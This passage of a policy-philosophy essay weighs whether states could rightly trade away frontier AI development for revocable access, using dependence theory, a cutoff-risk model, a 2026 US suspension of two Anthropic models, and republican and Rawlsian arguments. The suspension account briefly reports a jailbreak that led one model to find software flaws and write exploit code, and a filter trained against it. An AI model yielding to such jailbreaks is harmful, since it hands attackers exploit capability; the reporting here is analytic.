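A country that has signed the bargain can leave it only if it can manage without what the builder states supply. How much it depends on them is determined by how hard it would be to replace what they supply, which may have little to do with how much it buys. For example, a ministry might spend a lot on office software that ten companies sell and pay only a small fee for a model that detects cyberattacks, but losing the model would hurt it far more because it has no other way to detect them.

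A cutoff occurs when a supplier or its government withdraws a service. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman explained how the possibility of a cutoff gives one trading partner power over another. His best-known example is Nazi Germany's trade with southeastern Europe. By 1938 more than half of Bulgaria's trade was with Germany, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's. Ending that trade would have badly damaged Bulgaria and barely affected Germany.

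Hirschman argued that this influence grows with how much the weaker partner gains from the trade, and with how long and painful it would be to adjust to losing it. Generous terms can therefore make a country more dependent. Germany often paid its neighbours more than the world price for their crops, so their farmers could not easily find another buyer who would pay as much. Subsidised access to AI could make hospitals and firms in the country of forty million dependent in the same way. This is a problem for using access as compensation, because more valuable access also gives the country more to lose if it is cut off.

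### Harm before and after adjusting

In *Power and Interdependence* (1977), the political scientists Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye distinguish two ways in which a country can be exposed to events abroad. Sensitivity is the harm it suffers before it changes its policies in response. Vulnerability is the harm that remains after it has adapted as well as it can. Two countries that each import 35 per cent of their oil are about equally sensitive to a rise in its price. But if one can switch to its own wells at moderate cost and the other has none, the second is much more vulnerable.

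Two countries can be equally sensitive to losing a foreign AI model and still suffer different amounts of total harm. Suppose both lose the same model for a year, and each suffers 20 units of harm in the first month while its hospitals and banks work out what to do. One country has engineers who can install a free model on local machines, so it suffers only 30 more units over the rest of the year, for a total of 50. The other has closed its data centre and let its engineers go, so it suffers another 180, for a total of 200.

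### What a promise of access is worth

A simple model shows how much this matters to the value of the bargain. Let the service be worth *b* a year while it runs. Let *p* be the chance of a cutoff in any year, and *D* the damage a cutoff does, measured against never having used the service at all. The expected value of a year's access is then

(1 − *p*)*b* − *pD*.

If a country gains 10 when the service continues and loses 50 when it is cut off, the expected value of accepting the service is 10 − 60*p*, where *p* is the probability of a cutoff. This falls to zero when *p* is one in six, or about 17 per cent. A country that thinks the risk is higher than that would do better, on average, to refuse the service, even if it were free.

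Now suppose that the country comes to rely on the service so heavily that a cutoff would do damage of 200. The expected value is then 10 − 210*p*, which reaches zero at a risk of about 5 per cent. At a 10 per cent risk, access that was worth 4 to the country now has an expected value of −11, even though the builder states have made the same promise and are no less likely to keep it.

Heavier reliance normally brings some extra benefit. If it raised the benefit from 10 to 15, access would be worth 15 − 215*p*, and heavy use would be better than light use only if the risk *p* were below about 3 per cent. At 5 per cent, light use would be worth 7 and heavy use a little over 4. A country may still drift into heavy use. A hospital that drops its old system counts its own savings but has little reason to count how much its decision increases the harm a foreign government could do to the country.

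The model assumes that every cutoff is total and lasts a year, though a real one might last a week or affect only the newest systems. It covers one year at a time, although a 5 per cent annual risk amounts to a 40 per cent chance of at least one cutoff in ten years. It also treats the risk of a cutoff and the damage it would do as unrelated. In practice, a supplier's government is most likely to cut off access during a crisis, when the country would need it most, and the more damage a cutoff would do, the more that government might gain by threatening one. The model also counts no harm from a power to cut off access that is never used, though such a power may still be objectionable as a form of domination.

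The risk of being cut off is the hardest number to estimate. Governments had almost no experience to go on until June 2026, when the United States made a company end foreigners' access to two frontier models.

### The suspension of June 2026

The American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, using the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests about computer security. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* reports that around 50 organisations were allowed to use it. They used it to find and fix software flaws before attackers could exploit them.

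Three days later Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive. From then on the company would need a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, set no end date, made no exception for allies and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order applied to foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees.

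The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but they lost access as well. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched off both models for everyone because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. All its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

Customers had almost no notice. Anthropic says it received the letter at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and it disabled the models that evening. The company itself may have expected trouble. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, cites a Politico report that the administration had already asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that the company's chief executive had resisted.

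Anthropic and the government gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had used one to make Fable 5 identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic called the finding narrow and objected to its being used as grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress in July that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also said the decision had not gone through an interagency review and that a letter of this kind did not need one.

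The government relented in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, which Bove describes as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government's letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), also cleared the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Everyone else remained under the controls, so a French hospital still could not use Mythos 5, although a French engineer at an approved American company could.

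On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company had agreed in return to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on protocols for these models and future ones, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the option of reimposing the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

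Foreign users got back a slightly different product because Anthropic had trained a new filter. The filter blocked the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless requests during ordinary programming and passed them to the older Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 took longer to return abroad, and at the end of June Anthropic was still discussing with the government how to extend it to foreign partners.

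The foreign customers had done nothing to cause the suspension and could do nothing to end it. Anthropic made all of its commitments to the US government, and neither the company nor the government promised users abroad any warning next time. Good behaviour towards the United States would therefore be a poor guide for a country estimating *p*. The risk would also depend on each supplier's relations with its own government and on what researchers found in the product. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the government's voluntary procedure for new releases.

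### Britain's exposure

Some European lawmakers called America's power to cut off access a "kill switch", according to Sobhan. In Britain, Baroness Kidron asked in the House of Lords whether relying on American companies for health, education and security made the country vulnerable. Baroness Lloyd replied for the government that it wanted Britain to have "technologies that no one else can do without". This strategy is consistent with Hirschman's account, in which Germany had power over Bulgaria because the dependence was so one-sided.

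Fakti's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, citing the Financial Times, reports that British ministers asked the business department to estimate within weeks what losing access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI would cost the economy. Officials also wanted to know about the risks to cybersecurity. A government source told the newspaper that losing access for even a few weeks would hit the economy. The article also mentions £1.1 billion (a little over $1.4 billion) for computing equipment, which is about a quarter of what Abecassis and colleagues expect the leading chip cluster to cost in 2026.

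Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the June episode somewhat encouraging. Anthropic could not shut out only foreigners, so it had to withdraw the model from Americans too. A government that has to hurt its own companies to cut off an ally will presumably hesitate. Martin also warned that the United States could use access as leverage.

His encouraging point depends on a technical limitation that may not last. A company that checks its customers' identity in advance can exclude foreigners without affecting domestic customers, and the letter of 26 June, which listed approved organisations, already allowed something close to that. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners only. The director of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the company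 had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model.

Three weeks later the institute's position seemed to get worse. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to keep their latest releases from British testers until American officials had examined them. A senior US official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested OpenAI's flagship, GPT-6 Astra, before its public release that same month. In October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the institute was now testing the newest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as adding that anyone who relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of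 any outcome".

These disputes were mostly about testing and one specialised model, so most British firms would not have noticed them. But Britain is a close ally with a respected testing institute and much to offer in return. If its access can change from one month to the next, the country of forty million could hardly count on steadier access without a treaty guaranteeing it.

### Chinese models as a second source

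A country worried about American suppliers could turn to Chinese ones, which often charge less and publish their models' weights, but China has begun to consider limiting access to them. Outlook India's *China Mulls AI Export Controls as Tech Race With US Intensifies* cites a Reuters report from July that the Ministry of Commerce had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the most advanced models, both closed and open-weight.

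On 16 October the ministry published draft export controls, which the law firm Akin summarises in *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). Companies would need a licence to export a model's weights, source code or architecture if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's top ten in certain capabilities. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* names Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max as models of that size. The ministry said it wanted to prevent attacks on critical infrastructure and keep AI under human control.

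The draft would let foreigners use even the largest Chinese models through an API or an app, but putting such a model on machines abroad would count as an export. This is almost the reverse of the American order in June, which stopped people from using a model that had never left its developer's control. The drawback for a dependent country is that a supplier can withdraw API or app access at any time, while copies held abroad, which the supplier could not withdraw, would need a licence.

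The draft's practical effect is uncertain. It exempts technology that is already public, and the ministry has suggested that open-source releases could receive automatic approval. Thorbecke argues in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* that Beijing is making clear it can stop the flow of open models but is not doing so. Since October, Chinese companies have had to register exports of the listed technologies. Consultation on the draft ran until 15 November, and on 20 November Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled.

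### What substitutes would cover

The June suspension, which lasted 19 days, also suggests that a cutoff may do limited harm. If a model is worth 10 a year, a user who goes without it for 19 days loses about 0.5, provided that the user can return to its earlier way of working. Anthropic's older models kept working, other companies still sold theirs, and anyone with suitable machines could run open-weight models, which trail closed ones by several months. On this view, a cutoff sets a country back by some months of progress, and a treaty need not offer much to make up for the risk.

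For most everyday uses, such as translating contracts or answering customers, a firm that lost Fable 5 in June could go back to the model it had used the week before. This was easy partly because Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, so hardly anyone had reorganised their work around it. If an order cut off access after two years of use, the older model might no longer be available, and the staff who once did the work might have left.

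Switching takes effort, even to a good replacement. A legal note in the National Law Review advised companies to trace every internal tool that called the suspended models, including any that updated to them automatically. Companies also had to check customer contracts, data rules and their own validation procedures before sending the work elsewhere. A hospital would want to test a new model on its own scans before using it for patients, but an intensive care ward cannot always wait a fortnight. In Keohane and Nye's terms, substitutes greatly reduce a country's vulnerability but may do little to reduce its sensitivity.

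Several suppliers give less protection than their number suggests if they answer to the same government. Suppose each of two companies has a 10 per cent chance of being unavailable in a given year. The chance of losing both is 1 per cent if the causes are unrelated, but 10 per cent if the only cause is an order from one government that covers both. In the same month as the Anthropic order, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, as Sobhan reports. A customer who wanted an equally new American model could not simply switch companies. Chinese models offer diversification because a different government controls them, so the October draft matters even to countries that buy nothing from China today.

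Substitutes are most doubtful in cybersecurity, where being six months behind could matter a great deal, though it matters little for drafting letters. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model, could all identify the flaws in the Amazon report. That is good evidence that other models can find those flaws, although Anthropic had a strong interest in showing that its product was not uniquely dangerous. It is not evidence that they can do harder work. In the same post, Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws more effectively than any other model. A bank without Mythos 5 would have to rely on weaker tools, while an attacker with a comparable model could look for flaws that those tools miss.

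A government can find out whether a new model will help people make weapons only by testing that model. Testing an older or rival model is no substitute.

Weights already stored on a country's own machines are the best protection, since no supplier can switch them off from abroad. Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, notes that open weights also give businesses more control over their data and costs, though they often come without the training data or unrestricted rights to modify the model. If publication stopped, the country could keep using the models it had, but it would fall six months behind, then a year, then two, and the treaty would forbid it to train a better model itself.

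The calmer view therefore applies to today's market, but the bargain would leave fewer suppliers. If builder states also stopped their own companies from publishing model weights, a country that can now limit the damage of a cutoff to 50 might face damage nearer 200. Access that was worth having at a 15 per cent risk of cutoff would then be worth having only if the risk were below 5 per cent. Builder states would therefore have to make a cutoff less likely just to keep their offer as valuable as it is now.

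## Whether benefits can make up for domination and lost self-determination

If the builder states made a cutoff extremely unlikely, the country of forty million could plan on keeping its models, though a foreign official could still withdraw them by signing a letter. Some political philosophers think the country would have lost something important even if that never happened, and that better models would not make up for the loss.

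### The kindly master

Philosophers in the republican tradition start their argument from slavery. Philip Pettit, the tradition's best-known modern defender, recalls in *Domination and Subordination* (2026) that the Romans called a slave's master *dominus* and regarded the slave as unfree however much leeway the master allowed. In Pettit's terms, one agent dominates another if it has the power to interfere in the other's choices more or less at will. Interfering means removing an option, replacing it with another (for instance by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these.

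The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* describes a master who may legally whip his slaves but mostly leaves them alone. If freedom meant only the absence of interference, these slaves would have considerable freedom. A slave who learned to read his master's moods and stay in favour would become freer, although the master's rights over him had not changed. Republicans find these conclusions absurd, so they define freedom as non-domination. On their view, a kindly master's slaves are better off than a cruel master's, but they are still not free.

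The same reasoning applies to a colony whose rulers hardly govern it. If the colony wins independence and its new government passes more laws than the old one, its people face more interference but seem freer. In 1769, Joseph Priestley wrote of the lightly taxed American colonists that a power able to make them pay one penny could make them pay their last.

Two articles from 2010, both quoted in *On the Uses of Republican Theory*, extended the ideal of non-domination to relations between independent states. Pettit wanted states to identify basic international liberties "that they can each simultaneously enjoy". The political theorist Cécile Laborde saw non-domination as a reason for both lifting people out of absolute poverty and "curbing or neutralizing the power of dominant states". The bargain over AI could help reduce poverty by bringing good diagnosis to poor clinics, while doing nothing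 to curb dominant states. Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni later argued in *What is a Free State* that globalisation creates unchecked powers through which states and private organisations can dominate other states. Relying on a supplier of frontier AI could expose a state to both kinds of power, since the supplier is a company that has to obey its own government.

Pettit assumes that dominating a group matters only because of what it does to the group's members. A complaint about domination must therefore show that it affects ordinary people, such as patients whose treatment depends on a foreign company, or voters whose parliament is afraid to pass a law they want. A minister's embarrassment at having to please the company would not be enough.

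### Whether a supplier dominates its customers

Applied to the bargain, the republican argument runs as follows:

1. A supplier that can withdraw an essential service at will dominates the country that relies on it.
2. Domination is a loss even if the supplier never uses its power.
3. More benefits on the same terms do not reduce that power.
4. Benefits that the supplier can withdraw at will therefore cannot compensate for the loss.

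Not all trade counts as domination, even though any shop can turn a customer away, because most shops sell things people can do without or buy elsewhere. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable only when it affects people's basic liberties, the choices they need to live well in their society, and he adds that these vary with technology and culture. Losing the model that schedules its hospitals' operations might matter to the country of forty million, while losing a program that draws pictures hardly would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise reports that republicans worry about people who cannot meet their basic needs and so have to submit to an employer's or a donor's whims. They do not object to markets as such, and some think a well-ordered market reduces domination.

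In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit says that even refusing to sell something can be interference, as when a pharmacist refuses, without good reason, to sell a medicine that someone urgently needs. A country refused the AI benefits it was promised has a better complaint than the pharmacist's customer, because that promise was part of why it agreed not to build AI itself.

The philosopher Niko Kolodny takes the objection further. Any group could band together and overpower anyone else, so it seems that everyone is always dominated. Pettit replies that a power an agent already has is different from one an agent might later acquire. Ten rival suppliers might form a cartel, but until they do, no cartel has power over the country. A group can dominate someone without formal organisation, though. Pettit imagines a person entering a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the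 others would back him if he told the newcomer to leave.

By this test, a government that can order all its companies to stop serving foreigners already has power over the country, and in June 2026 the United States used such a power against one company. The bargain could also create a new body with power over the country. Suppose the country now plays American and Chinese suppliers off against each other, and the treaty then sets up a council of builder states that jointly decides who receives access. The council would have much more power over the country than the limited power each rival had separately.

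Some suppliers dominate their customers, but only if the service is essential, the customer cannot replace it in time, and the supplier can withdraw it without answering to anyone.

### Power that nobody uses

The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer deny that domination is a separate loss. They think freedom is the absence of interference, and *Liberal vs. Republican Notions of Freedom* sets out their claim that how free people are overall depends partly on how likely others are to interfere with them. They therefore have their own explanation of what is wrong with having a kindly master. His mood may change, and in the meantime a slave who has to flatter him is not free to be rude and go unpunished.

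Suppose the chance of a cutoff next year is 1 per cent if the country votes with its supplier's government at the United Nations, and 20 per cent if it votes against. The country then cannot vote against that government without making its service less secure. Carter and Kramer can count this as a loss of freedom even if the country always votes with that government and the supplier never cuts it off. Much of what people dislike about unused power is that it affects behaviour without anyone exercising it.

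The two sides disagree when the chance of interference is 1 per cent however the country votes. Carter and Kramer would then say that the country has lost very little. Pettit thinks it has two reasons for concern. One is the risk of interference, which matters less as it shrinks. The other is that the country is in someone's power, which is true however low the risk. Republicans also distinguish between ways of making interference unlikely. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, their ideal is to reduce the master's power rather than improve his character.

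If the supplier's goodwill were unconditional, it would be hard to name anything its power prevented the country from doing. The country's people might resent that power, but resentment alone seems a fairly small loss compared with better hospitals. However, unconditional goodwill is rare between governments and seldom outlasts the people who feel it. Suppose the annual risk of a cutoff is 1 per cent under a friendly government and 20 per cent under a hostile one, and each holds office for ten years of a twenty-year treaty. The chance that the service runs without a break is 0.99¹⁰ × 0.8¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. If requiring an independent panel to approve every cutoff kept the annual risk at 1 per cent under both governments, the chance would be about 82 per cent. Someone who cares only about probabilities therefore has good reason to want legal limits on the supplier too, and the dispute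 matters less for the design of a treaty than for the theory of freedom.

Kolodny has a rival account of the wrong, on which people object to ranking below another person. He thinks it is a category mistake to say that a person ranks below a collective body such as a state. On his view, the country's engineers might have a complaint against foreign colleagues who treated them as inferiors, but the country itself would have none. Pettit answers that people under a master complain first of his power, whatever it does to their rank. Kolodny also holds that unequal power is less objectionable when it is brief, limited in scope, easy to escape or subject to egalitarian rules. A ten-year agreement that covered only frontier training would be much less objectionable by those standards than a permanent one on which every public service came to depend.

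### More benefits and the same power

A supplier that doubles the number of free requests a country may send to its model can still cut the country off. If the country's hospitals come to rely on the larger allowance, the supplier's power grows, as Hirschman saw in Germany's trade with Bulgaria. But one can reduce domination either by limiting the dominant party's power or by making the other party less dependent on it, and some benefits do the second. Money already in the treasury, engineers who know how to run a model, and weights on the country's own machines all make a cutoff less threatening. The objection to larger allowances does not apply to these benefits, because the supplier cannot take them back.

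A country can use a revocable benefit to become less dependent. In the earlier example, a service was worth 10 a year and its loss would cause damage of 200, so its expected value was 10 − 210*p*, where *p* was the annual risk of a cutoff. Suppose the government spends 4 a year on a fallback that reduces the damage to 50. The expected value becomes 6 − 60*p*, which is higher whenever the risk is above about 2.7 per cent. Republicans would see a reason to keep the fallback even when the risk is lower, because it also reduces the supplier's power over the country.

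Revocable benefits do not restore the independence a country has lost, but they may still outweigh the loss, which would make them what Goodin calls ends-displacing compensation. The conclusion that they cannot compensate is therefore too strong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about parents and children. Parents have a good deal of arbitrary power over their children, yet the relationship as a whole is extremely valuable. That does not mean the power makes it valuable, and laws that gave children rights improved family life by limiting that power. Similarly, a government whose people are dying of treatable diseases could be right to accept a diagnostic service that a foreign state can withdraw. But builder states could not cite the lives saved to justify keeping the power to withdraw the service at will, unless the service would be impossible without that power.

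### Power under shared rules

Someone can have power over another person without being free to use it at will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the key to her alcohol cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob can keep her from her own drink, but he does not dominate her, because he is following her instructions. A country might agree that inspectors may shut down a data centre if they find a forbidden model being trained there. If the country accepted the rule for its own safety and its neighbours', the inspectors who enforce it resemble Bob. But a builder state that cut off the country's hospitals from AI during a quarrel over fishing rights would be acting at will.

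Republican theorists disagree about what makes power arbitrary. On a procedural view, power is not arbitrary if effective, publicly known rules reliably control it. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must share in controlling it. A treaty might allow cutoffs of AI access on only three grounds and require proof before a court. That could satisfy the procedural view even if the excluded states had no vote, but it would not satisfy the democratic one.

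The two views differ less on who should be able to change the rules. If the council in the MIRI draft could amend the treaty for everyone, any limit on cutoffs would last only as long as its members wanted. This would also fail the procedural test, which requires the constraints to hold when circumstances change. Excluded states therefore need some control over amendments even if they care only about predictable rules.

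A state can share in control without having a veto. Its one vote in an assembly of 190 states would seldom decide anything, but the same is true of a citizen's vote in a national election. Pettit suggests that people are secure enough when they can look one another in the eye without the other's power to interfere giving them good reason for fear or deference. He does not require complete protection, and he allows that social norms can sometimes take the place of law. By the same test, a state is secure enough if its delegates could publicly oppose a builder state without having to worry about the effect on hospitals at home.

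Making the rules jointly would remove the domination but not the restriction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary community that regulates its members' lives in minute detail, always by fair and public procedures. Few people would want to live there, which suggests that freedom from interference has some value of its own. A country that lost a fair vote on banning AI development would still be unable to build AI, and it could ask for compensation for its lost income or security.

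### Whether Rawls's rule for citizens applies to states

A self-determining people is free from other people's power and also makes and carries out its own decisions. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives the best-known argument that money cannot make up for the loss of liberties of this sort. His first principle guarantees every citizen equal basic liberties, such as the vote, free speech and freedom of conscience, and it takes priority over his second, which governs economic inequalities. A society therefore may not take away some people's votes and compensate them with higher incomes. It may restrict a basic liberty only for the sake of liberty, for example to keep the public order that people need to speak and vote safely. Rawls thus ranks liberty above money, whereas Raz denies that some goods can be ranked at all.

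A share of AI revenue, however large, would be the wrong kind of compensation for denying states a basic liberty, but the right to build is a weaker candidate for a basic liberty than some alternatives. Rawls keeps his list of basic liberties short and explicitly leaves out the right to own the means of production, which a frontier model seems closer to than it does to a political liberty such as voting. Pettit also requires that everyone be able to exercise a basic liberty at the same time. If each new frontier project adds to a danger that everyone shares, states cannot all safely exercise a right to build. Reliable use of existing models and the freedom to make their own laws without threats from a supplier are better candidates, because all states could have them at once.

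Rawls also gives liberty its full priority only in societies prosperous enough for people to make real use of it. A poorer society may accept less liberty if it needs the economic gains to reach that point. A state that cannot yet keep its clinics powered would have a stronger case for accepting the bargain than South Korea or France, but that case would not hold permanently as the state grew richer.

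Rawls based the priority of liberty on the interests of persons, who would not risk their religion or conscience for a higher income, but a state has no conscience to protect. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), his account of international relations, he described peoples as free, independent and equal, and bound by their treaties. He also allowed that larger and smaller peoples might make different contributions to their common organisations and receive different returns. These principles do not obviously forbid one people to leave frontier AI to another, so long as both remain independent and the arrangement serves ends they share.

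The priority of liberty does seem to carry over in one respect. Citizens exercise some of their basic liberties through their state. Suppose the country's parliament votes to tax foreign AI companies, the supplier's government hints at a cutoff, and parliament repeals the tax the next day. The citizens can still vote, but their votes no longer settle a matter that a legislature ought to be able to settle. On Rawls's view, a larger share of AI revenue could not make up for that. However, the objection is to the threat, and a country that could build its own models but still relied on foreign chips might face the same threat.

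### Benefits and colonial rule

Defenders of empire often pointed to the railways, schools and law courts it left behind. In *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, the political philosopher Lea Ypi looks for an objection that would hold even if colonial rule had been benign. She argues that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies its members "equal and reciprocal terms of cooperation". An association can deny these terms when one side imposes it on the other, or when one side makes the decisions once it exists. Both were true of most historical colonies. Benefits such as railways repair neither fault, because the people who receive them still have no say in who governs them.

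Ypi does not rely on a people's prior right to its territory. She points out that European writers used theories of land rights to defend colonisation. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel argued that hunting peoples in North America held more land than they needed and had no reason to complain if more industrious nations took part of it. His argument resembles the claim that a country which would never have built a good model loses nothing when others forbid it to try. That claim may be correct about the country's income, but it does not address who had the authority to decide.

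Ypi takes her positive account largely from Immanuel Kant, who thought that foreigners may offer to trade or settle but may not force anyone to accept. He also required that a contract for land not take "advantage of the ignorance of those inhabitants". Ypi thinks an offer that one side can impose is more like a threat. People who receive an offer may have a moral duty to discuss fair terms, but if they refuse, the other side is still not entitled to use force.

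The bargain would depart from this ideal if a few builder states wrote the terms, denied chips to states that refused and kept a veto for themselves. Kant's worry about ignorance also applies, because frontier companies and their governments know the most about unreleased models and can better judge what an excluded state is giving up. That state's signature would not be enough to make the bargain fair. The British East India Company began as an association of just over a hundred merchants and, as Ypi recounts, worked for more than two hundred years with Indian authorities, who agreed to its trading posts, privileges and monopolies.

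The bargain also differs greatly from colonialism. Colonialism, as Ypi defines it, subjugates one people to another and brings a dependent territory under political and economic control. The country of forty million would keep its government, its courts and nearly all of its laws, but lose control over one technology. This is closer to what Ypi calls a seriously unequal alliance, which she considers a related wrong. Calling it colonial would exaggerate the loss, unless the country came to depend on AI so widely that the builder states could dictate its policy in other areas.

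Her argument does not support an unlimited right to build either. She argues that a people's claim to territory depends on fair institutions for settling conflicts with others. By the same reasoning, a state whose models endanger its neighbours cannot claim that building them concerns it alone, and it should help set up a body in which those neighbours have a say. The builder states have the same duty, because their models endanger the excluded states.

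Philosophers dispute whom such an arrangement wrongs. *The Colonized and the Wrong of Colonialism* (2018) discusses Laura Valentini's objection that Ypi does not make clear whether colonialism denies equal terms to the colonised individuals or to the group they form. The answer would matter in practice for an AI treaty. Giving every person the same rights to use AI would treat individuals equally but leave their states without a voice. A seat on the governing council would give a state a voice but might do little for a minority that its government ignored. Excluded states are organised bodies that can negotiate and vote, so the idea of denying equal terms to a group is at least clear in their case.

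### Signing the right away

A country might reply that this argument is patronising. If it prefers services to independence, others should respect its choice, and being able to make such choices is part of self-determination.

International law supports this reply. In March 1921 Germany refused to let the British steamship *Wimbledon* through the Kiel Canal with munitions bound for Poland, which was at war with Soviet Russia. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the canal open to the ships of all countries at peace with it, but Germany argued that the treaty could not take away its sovereign right to remain neutral. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany in 1923. It held that a state does not give up its sovereignty by binding itself to a treaty, because the right to make such commitments is part of sovereignty.

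Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under the threat of a renewed invasion. Today the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) makes a treaty void if one side obtained it by an unlawful threat or use of force. The states that negotiated the convention condemned economic pressure in a separate declaration, but did not make it a ground for voiding a treaty. A country that gave up the right to build AI in exchange for shared benefits because a coalition had cut off its chips would therefore probably remain legally bound, whether or not the pressure was morally justified.

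Consenting to someone's power over you does not remove it. Someone who freely agrees to serve a kind master has less to complain of than someone born into slavery, but the master can still do as he likes. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that the law should refuse to enforce a contract in which people sell themselves into slavery. His reason was that we normally respect people's choices for the sake of their liberty, and this choice would end it. He also suggested that almost every commitment, except those about money, should allow some way to withdraw.

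A promise not to train large models is far narrower in scope than slavery, but Mill's worry about withdrawal still applies. A treaty that a state could leave after a year's notice would formally pass his test, but in practice the state might have to surrender its chips when it left, and its engineers might have gone abroad long before. The more the bargain weakens a country's ability to manage alone, the less its original consent can justify keeping it in the bargain twenty years later.

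The people who sign may also lack the authority to give up the right. Pettit has argued that only states which represent their people can claim protection from domination by other states. *The Domination of States* disagrees, arguing that anyone who dominates a state, even an unrepresentative one, also dominates its people, because the people lose some of their power to constitute their own political order. It also denies that other gains could compensate them for this loss. If that power belongs to the people, a dictator has no right to trade it away. A similar issue arose after colonial rule. According to Ypi, the United Nations affirmed permanent sovereignty over natural resources partly because people were asking whether newly independent states could reject contracts their colonial rulers had signed.

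A democracy that replaced a dictator could say the same about an AI treaty he had signed for money. It would have a good case against the payment and the length of the commitment, but a weaker one for immediately training a dangerous model, because the reason to forbid that never depended on the dictator's signature. Builder states would have less to fear from a change of government if they based the ban on safety and bound themselves by it too than if they simply bought a promise.

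Elected governments face a similar problem because they also bind people who are not yet born. Thomas Jefferson thought laws and public debts should therefore expire. In a 1789 letter to James Madison, he calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, and he proposed that as the limit. Few states have followed him, with good reason, since nobody would lend for thirty years to a government whose debts lapsed after nineteen. Future people also have an interest in their ancestors not causing a catastrophe, which repealing a law could not undo. They might well endorse a ban that kept them safe, but they would be less likely to endorse losing the right to build in return for services their grandparents had already used up. An agreement that had to be renewed every ten or fifteen years, with payments that continued as long as the ban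 did, would leave more of the decision to the people who had to live under it.

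## What earlier bargains delivered

Since the 1960s, several governments have accepted limits on a dangerous technology in return for benefits. Others made no formal concessions but came to rely on a promised supply of fuel or vaccines. Their experience shows how reliable such promises are when the supplier comes under pressure.

### Nuclear energy for states without the bomb

The closest precedent for the bargain is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The official text, UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which five countries had done. Every other party promises in Article II never to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accepts inspections by the IAEA, the nuclear agency that Stafford and Trager took as their model.

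In return, Article IV of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes. All parties also agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and knowledge, with due consideration for the needs of developing areas. The article does not specify a quantity, price, date or supplier, so a country that wanted a reactor and did not get one would struggle to show that anyone had broken a promise. Japan and South Korea built large nuclear industries as members of the treaty, while many poorer members have received mainly training, medical equipment and help with farming.

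Article V of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is much more specific, but it delivered nothing. In the 1960s some engineers hoped to dig canals and harbours with nuclear explosions. The nuclear-weapon states promised to share any benefits of such explosions at the lowest possible charge, excluding research and development costs. Neither superpower ever supplied an explosion under Article V, because the explosions proved dirty and uneconomic. A treaty that promised excluded states one particular kind of AI service could become just as useless within a few years.

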